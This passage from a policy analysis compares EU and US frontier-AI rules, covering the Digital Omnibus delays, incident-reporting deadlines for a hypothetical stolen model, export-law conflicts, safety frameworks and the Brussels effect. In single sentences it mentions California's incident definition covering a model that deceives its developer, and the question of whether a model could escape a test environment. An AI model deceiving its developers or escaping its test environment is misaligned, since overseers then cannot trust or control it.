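Europe's smaller supply of venture capital is the best-documented alternative explanation. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013, American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones. The gap is therefore older than the AI Act and the GDPR, although either law could have made it harder to close. The gap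 matters more for AI than for most software because developers must spend so much on a frontier model before it earns anything. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI companies now receive nearly half of the world's venture capital.

Europe also has less of the infrastructure that frontier developers need. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in a large sample of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American companies did. A developer can rent computers abroad, but then some of the investment and technical experience goes abroad as well.

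Another obstacle is that different languages, tax rules and company laws still divide the EU's single market. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that the remaining barriers between member states are equivalent to a tariff of about 110 percent on services. A Californian start-up can sell to the whole of the United States far more easily than a French one can sell to the whole of the EU. Draghi's report also lists regulation among the causes of Europe's weakness, but a single EU rulebook may still be easier for companies than 27 national ones.

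Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada had no binding law for frontier developers, yet by July 2026 no developer headquartered there had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Having no such law was not enough to produce a domestic rival to OpenAI or Anthropic. This doesn't show that binding rules are harmless, but it suggests that repealing the EU AI Act would do little without more capital and computing power.

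### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to make the Act cheaper and easier to apply. It became law on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed those rules because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was expected. The law firm CMS gives the same reasons.

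| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support it |
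| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

Frontier developers gained little from the Omnibus. One amendment simplified how the Commission approves codes of practice, but the duties that the Code covers stayed the same.

The European Commission's estimated savings from the AI proposal also have almost nothing to do with frontier models. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts them at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year and lists none for providers of general-purpose models. The largest item, almost €223 million, comes from relieving companies of the duty to train their staff, which the Commission assumed would save about 223,000 companies €1,000 each.

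Parliament and the member states kept a softer version of that duty, so companies will save less than the Commission calculated. Without the savings tied to that duty, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million. Most of this comes from postponing the high-risk rules. That estimate assumes that missing standards would raise compliance costs by 34 percent, a figure taken from a survey question that 40 percent of respondents could not answer with a number.

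Supporters of the changes often cite a much larger figure, the savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 promised in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws, including those on privacy and data. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites it as evidence of a heavy burden and welcomes the proposal as necessary relief for start-ups and smaller companies. Industry has a good argument about timing, since a small company that builds a compliance system before the standards appear may have to pay again to change it.

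More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package in November 2025, calling it a rollback of digital rights. Postponing the rules means that someone unfairly rejected by recruitment software in early 2027 will not have the protection the original timetable promised. The Commission accepted that the delay could hold back benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly.

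The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates one-sided and warns that looser rules could strengthen foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. Some amendments may also create new legal uncertainty. A study for the European Parliament (Skiotytė, in *A Digital Omnibus*) distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the level of protection. Letting a company file a shorter form is simplification. Delaying the high-risk rules also reduces protection during the delay.

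Lower compliance costs may not increase growth much. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) argues that European digital services need more than the omnibus to become competitive.

### Can clear rules increase trust and adoption?

The European Commission says that the AI Act lets Europeans trust AI, and that the Act and related EU programmes strengthen investment and uptake. This is plausible. A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if the supplier has to document its limits, and a shared standard can save each customer from devising its own tests. Companies may also invest more confidently if they expect the rules to last. Postponing the rules shortly before they apply weakens that confidence, particularly among companies that prepared on time.

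Economists have debated a similar idea about environmental rules since the 1990s. The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed regulation can lead companies to innovate enough to offset some or all of its cost. Tomić and Dragičević report some evidence that regulation encourages innovation, but whether companies benefit overall is still disputed.

The trust argument has hardly been tested for AI, because the rules most likely to reassure job applicants, patients and borrowers do not apply until December 2027 or later. According to the Commission, 13.5 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees use AI, compared with 41 percent of large companies, but it is unclear from these figures whether distrust, cost or a lack of skills keeps the others from using it. A convincing study would have to compare adoption before and after the high-risk rules start, preferably for both the uses they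 cover and similar uses they do not.

Greater trust would not necessarily help European developers either. American companies that comply with the Act can sell to the same reassured customers, and they already have the leading models. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) predicts that the Act will reduce the EU's dependence on American providers, but only if the EU also reforms its capital markets.

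## Do the two approaches produce conflicting rules?

The two approaches have rarely produced conflicting rules so far. A developer can follow the AI Act, the American state laws and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct at the same time, because the stricter text usually covers most of the looser one's provisions. After a security breach, a developer is less likely to face conflicting rules than duplicate reporting in the EU and the American states and no AI-specific reporting duty in Japan, the United Kingdom or Canada. The clearest risk of conflict is that US export law could stop a company from giving European officials access to a model.

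Rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another. They duplicate each other when the company has to do much the same work twice, such as reporting one accident to two authorities on different forms. A gap exists where no rule applies, so the company need not report the accident at all. People often call all three "fragmentation", but they need different remedies. One government has to change or waive its rule to end a conflict, and a gap needs a new rule. Duplication needs only a shared form or mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts compliance with another's rules.

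### Whom must a developer tell about a stolen model?

Suppose a Californian developer discovers on 1 February 2027 that thieves have copied the parameters of its best model. The company sells the model in every G7 state, used more than 10^26 operations to train it, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The table covers only rules about AI.

| Place or text | Deadline if nobody is hurt | Deadline if someone dies as a result | Who receives the report, and under which text |
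|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | 5 days | 10 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; Article 55 and the Code of Practice |
| California | No duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour alert; SB 53 |
| New York | No duty | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour alert; RAISE Act |
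| Japan | No binding duty | No binding duty | No one |
| United Kingdom | No binding duty | No binding duty | No one |
| Canada | No duty | No duty | No one |
| Hiroshima Code | None set | None set | Public authorities, "as appropriate"; action 4 |

If nobody is hurt, only the European deadline of 6 February applies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the theft of parameters as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same words. The 24-hour alert doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

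The EU's five-day deadline comes from the voluntary Code, which Meta refused to sign. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, so Meta could argue that the theft of a model's parameters is not reportable on its own. The AI Office might reply that losing the parameters is serious harm to property, but no court has considered the question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act's definition with others.

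Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the connection on 12 February. New York's deadline is 15 February, the EU's deadline for reporting the death is 22 February, and California's is 27 February. New York's period can also start earlier than California's, because it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit as New York but requires the report to go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

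The developer might never learn of the death. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a company can detect the theft of its model's parameters but not the resulting harm outside its systems. It proposes reporting before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a model that can help make biological weapons could meet all three conditions. The study also quotes a broader Californian definition that includes property damage, but that definition comes from the law's whistleblower section and does not extend the duty to report.

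The largest gap is outside the EU and the United States. Schwab and colleagues found no Canadian provision on reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. The only British provision that covers developers is a non-binding evaluation template. Japan's procurement guidelines have public bodies and their suppliers report AI incidents, so a developer that sells to a Japanese ministry may have to report some incidents to it. The stolen model would be as dangerous to a hospital in Osaka or Toronto as to one in Milan, but the Japanese and Canadian governments would depend on the company, another government or the press to tell them about the theft.

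Other laws could fill part of this gap. If the thieves also took customers' personal data, the GDPR would require a report to a data protection authority within 72 hours. That report would concern the people whose data leaked and might include little about what the stolen model can do.

### Could one report satisfy everyone?

One document could contain nearly everything the authorities want. The EU's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could write the European report, add a few sentences for each state and send it to all the authorities within 72 hours. Companies don't have to finish investigating before the deadlines, because the Code lets them note what they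 don't yet know and both states accept amended reports.

These would still be legally separate reports. California and New York can each accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict, but neither law lets the state accept a foreign one. A report to the AI Office therefore does not meet either state's reporting requirement. A company that reported under the federal standard would have to send New York a copy of its report, but not necessarily California.

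The federal standard could even be a guidance document. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but failed to meet it would break state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding through the states. Federal law does not yet require developers to report frontier AI incidents, but this arrangement could reduce duplication within the United States without Congress replacing the state laws.

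A common definition of an incident would help more than a common reporting form. The OECD's definition covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and closely resembles the AI Act's. California's definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one has yet been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard reporting template, but authorities using it could still disagree about which events to include.

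Even with a shared template, the authorities could miss a pattern across incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample whose job is to combine incident reports from different developers and look for common failures. For example, if thieves used the same method against three companies, each company would report only its own loss.

### When export law meets the AI Act

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an example of how US and EU rules could conflict, although the two never applied at the same time. The Commerce Department lifted its controls about a month before the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models.

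If the US government issued a similar order now, a company that let European officials test its model without a licence would risk prosecution at home. If it refused to allow the test, the European Commission could fine it. The company could apply for a licence, or argue that it had not broken EU law intentionally or negligently, but either might fail.

The European Commission's Code of Practice deals with part of this problem by letting companies redact model reports where national security law requires it. For incident reports, however, the Code mentions only redactions that EU law requires, so a company could not rely on it to withhold information that the US government had restricted.

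California's SB 53 avoids this kind of conflict with the federal government because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law pre-empts it. The EU and the United States have no comparable rule for deciding whose law takes precedence.

### Where the texts already agree

The documents ask developers to take many of the same steps but differ in how much detail they require and who sees the results.

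| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full copy to the AI Office; assessment at least every 12 months | Published online, with some redactions; yearly review | Companies should disclose their risk management policies |
| Danger thresholds | Company chooses and justifies measurable tiers | Company describes its own thresholds | None |
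| Evaluation | Required for each systemic risk | Company describes its method and publishes a summary of results | Testing before release and at other checkpoints |
| Outside evaluators | Independent evaluators get free access | Company says how far it used them | Companies should combine their own tests with independent ones |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Not required | Not required |

All of these texts also cover securing model parameters and responding to incidents. None sets a single level of danger at which every company must stop. A developer with a good safety framework could therefore use most of it everywhere, sending the full version to EU regulators and publishing a redacted one for the American states.

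A company would have to give the same account of the risks in its European report and on its website. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so calling a danger serious in the report and minor on the website could break their laws. But the states might never see the report, because the AI Office keeps such documents confidential.

The texts overlap partly because all of them draw on what developers were already doing. California's legislature wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the Code's third draft with measures leading companies had adopted voluntarily. METR (2025) has since drafted an outline for safety frameworks that marks which parts come from the Code or the Act,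 so companies can see what the EU expects them to add.

The two approaches differ most on outside audits. Under the Code, a company assesses for itself whether it has followed its framework and explains any failures. Illinois will require outside auditors to write a report explaining each failure to comply with its law, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The AI Office could use these audits as evidence, but they would not show that a company had met the more detailed European commitments.

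### Does the Hiroshima framework connect the systems?

Business at OECD, the business group that advises the OECD, called the G7's reporting framework a "promising potential tool for driving coherent global AI governance" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (April 2025). A company could use the framework to explain its practices once, in a format that every G7 government recognises.

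No G7 regulator appears to accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own requirements. The OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A regulator would also take a risk by relying on a report that nobody had checked.

The reports also describe how an organisation manages AI in general, while the AI Office needs evidence about a particular model and an incident authority needs details of a particular incident. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of the safeguards that companies report, notes that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces. It describes version 2.0 of the framework as an improvement but recommends that reporting frameworks require companies to connect each safeguard to a risk. The EU's Code already requires an analysis of each systemic risk.

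The Hiroshima framework can still save some work. A company can reuse its answers, and a government without an AI regulator can read them to learn what companies normally do. For now, the framework helps companies and officials use the same terms, but each authority has to make its own decision.

### Is there a Brussels effect for frontier AI?

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because global companies apply them everywhere or because other governments copy them. The Code's chairs hoped for something like this. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, they called it a possible "starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought the Code might indicate what other governments would come to expect.

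EU law appears to influence companies. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that in the first 20 Hiroshima reports, organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Only three of those organisations were based in the EU, so its law matters to foreign companies too. But a company can cite a law without changing a product because of it, and the reports do not show what the companies would have done without the law.

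Whether companies apply EU rules worldwide depends on how easily they can treat Europe separately. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph argues that companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR and then had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

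Iradukunda's argument is convincing for safeguards built into a model during training. If a company removes dangerous biology from the training data, users in Ohio and Lyon get the same protection. The argument is weaker for safeguards that a company can switch off. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different protections, so a developer could in principle offer Europeans a more restricted version. A confidential report to the AI Office also does little for the public outside the EU.

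There is less evidence that governments are copying the Code. SB 53 does not mention the Code or the AI Act, and its stated sources are a Californian expert group and industry practice. New York's governor then agreed amendments with the legislature to align the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, though some summaries, including that of Levi and colleagues, still give New York's old figure of 100.

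Outside the United States, South Korea has gone furthest towards the European model. Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only other jurisdiction in their sample to impose binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI, with a threshold based on training computation. Japan's planned duties on safety and incident reporting also resemble parts of the AI Act. The governments may have copied these rules, or they may have reached the same answer to the same problem independently.

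The EU made the AI Act harder to copy by postponing its high-risk rules at the last minute. Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement make the Act a poor example for other countries. This argument is weaker against copying only the Act's rules for frontier developers, which took effect on time.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

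The US government has used trade talks to press the EU over its digital laws. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. The European Commission replied that its laws were not part of the negotiations.

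It is hard to tell how much this pressure has affected the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus five days before Lutnick spoke, and it had another reason to postpone the high-risk rules because the standards were late. It sent formal requests to American developers in 2026 despite the threats. But it has not fined any of them under the Act, and a large fine could bring tariffs on the EU.

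American pressure may discourage other governments more than it has the EU. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A tax is different from a safety law, but a Canadian or British minister considering binding rules for American developers would have reason to take the case into account.

### Technical standards

A common technical standard would be a more practical way to reduce duplication than asking every government to pass the same law. California and New York already require developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their safety frameworks. Under the EU's Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. One detailed standard for testing frontier models could therefore help a company in all three places.

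ISO/IEC 42001 sets international requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists 72 kinds of practice. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) maps both onto the AI Act so that companies can reuse evidence, though the mapping still needs testing on real systems. The paper also states that neither ISO certification nor following NIST's framework amounts to compliance with the Act. The harmonised European standards that would give companies a presumption of conformity were still awaiting adoption when the paper appeared in August 2026.

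*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also finds that all three documents deal only partly with general-purpose models and AI agents. A certificate showing that a company has a sound process for managing AI would be little evidence of whether its newest model could escape a test environment. To assess that, governments need agreed methods of testing models, which the international network of AI institutes is trying to develop. The Code gives the network's work some weight in the EU, because signatories identifying risks must consider any information from the network that the AI Office has endorsed for that purpose.

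Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" from 2028, but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI safety. Auditors need them sooner than that, because the companies that signed the White House Accord must hire auditors by the end of December 2026.
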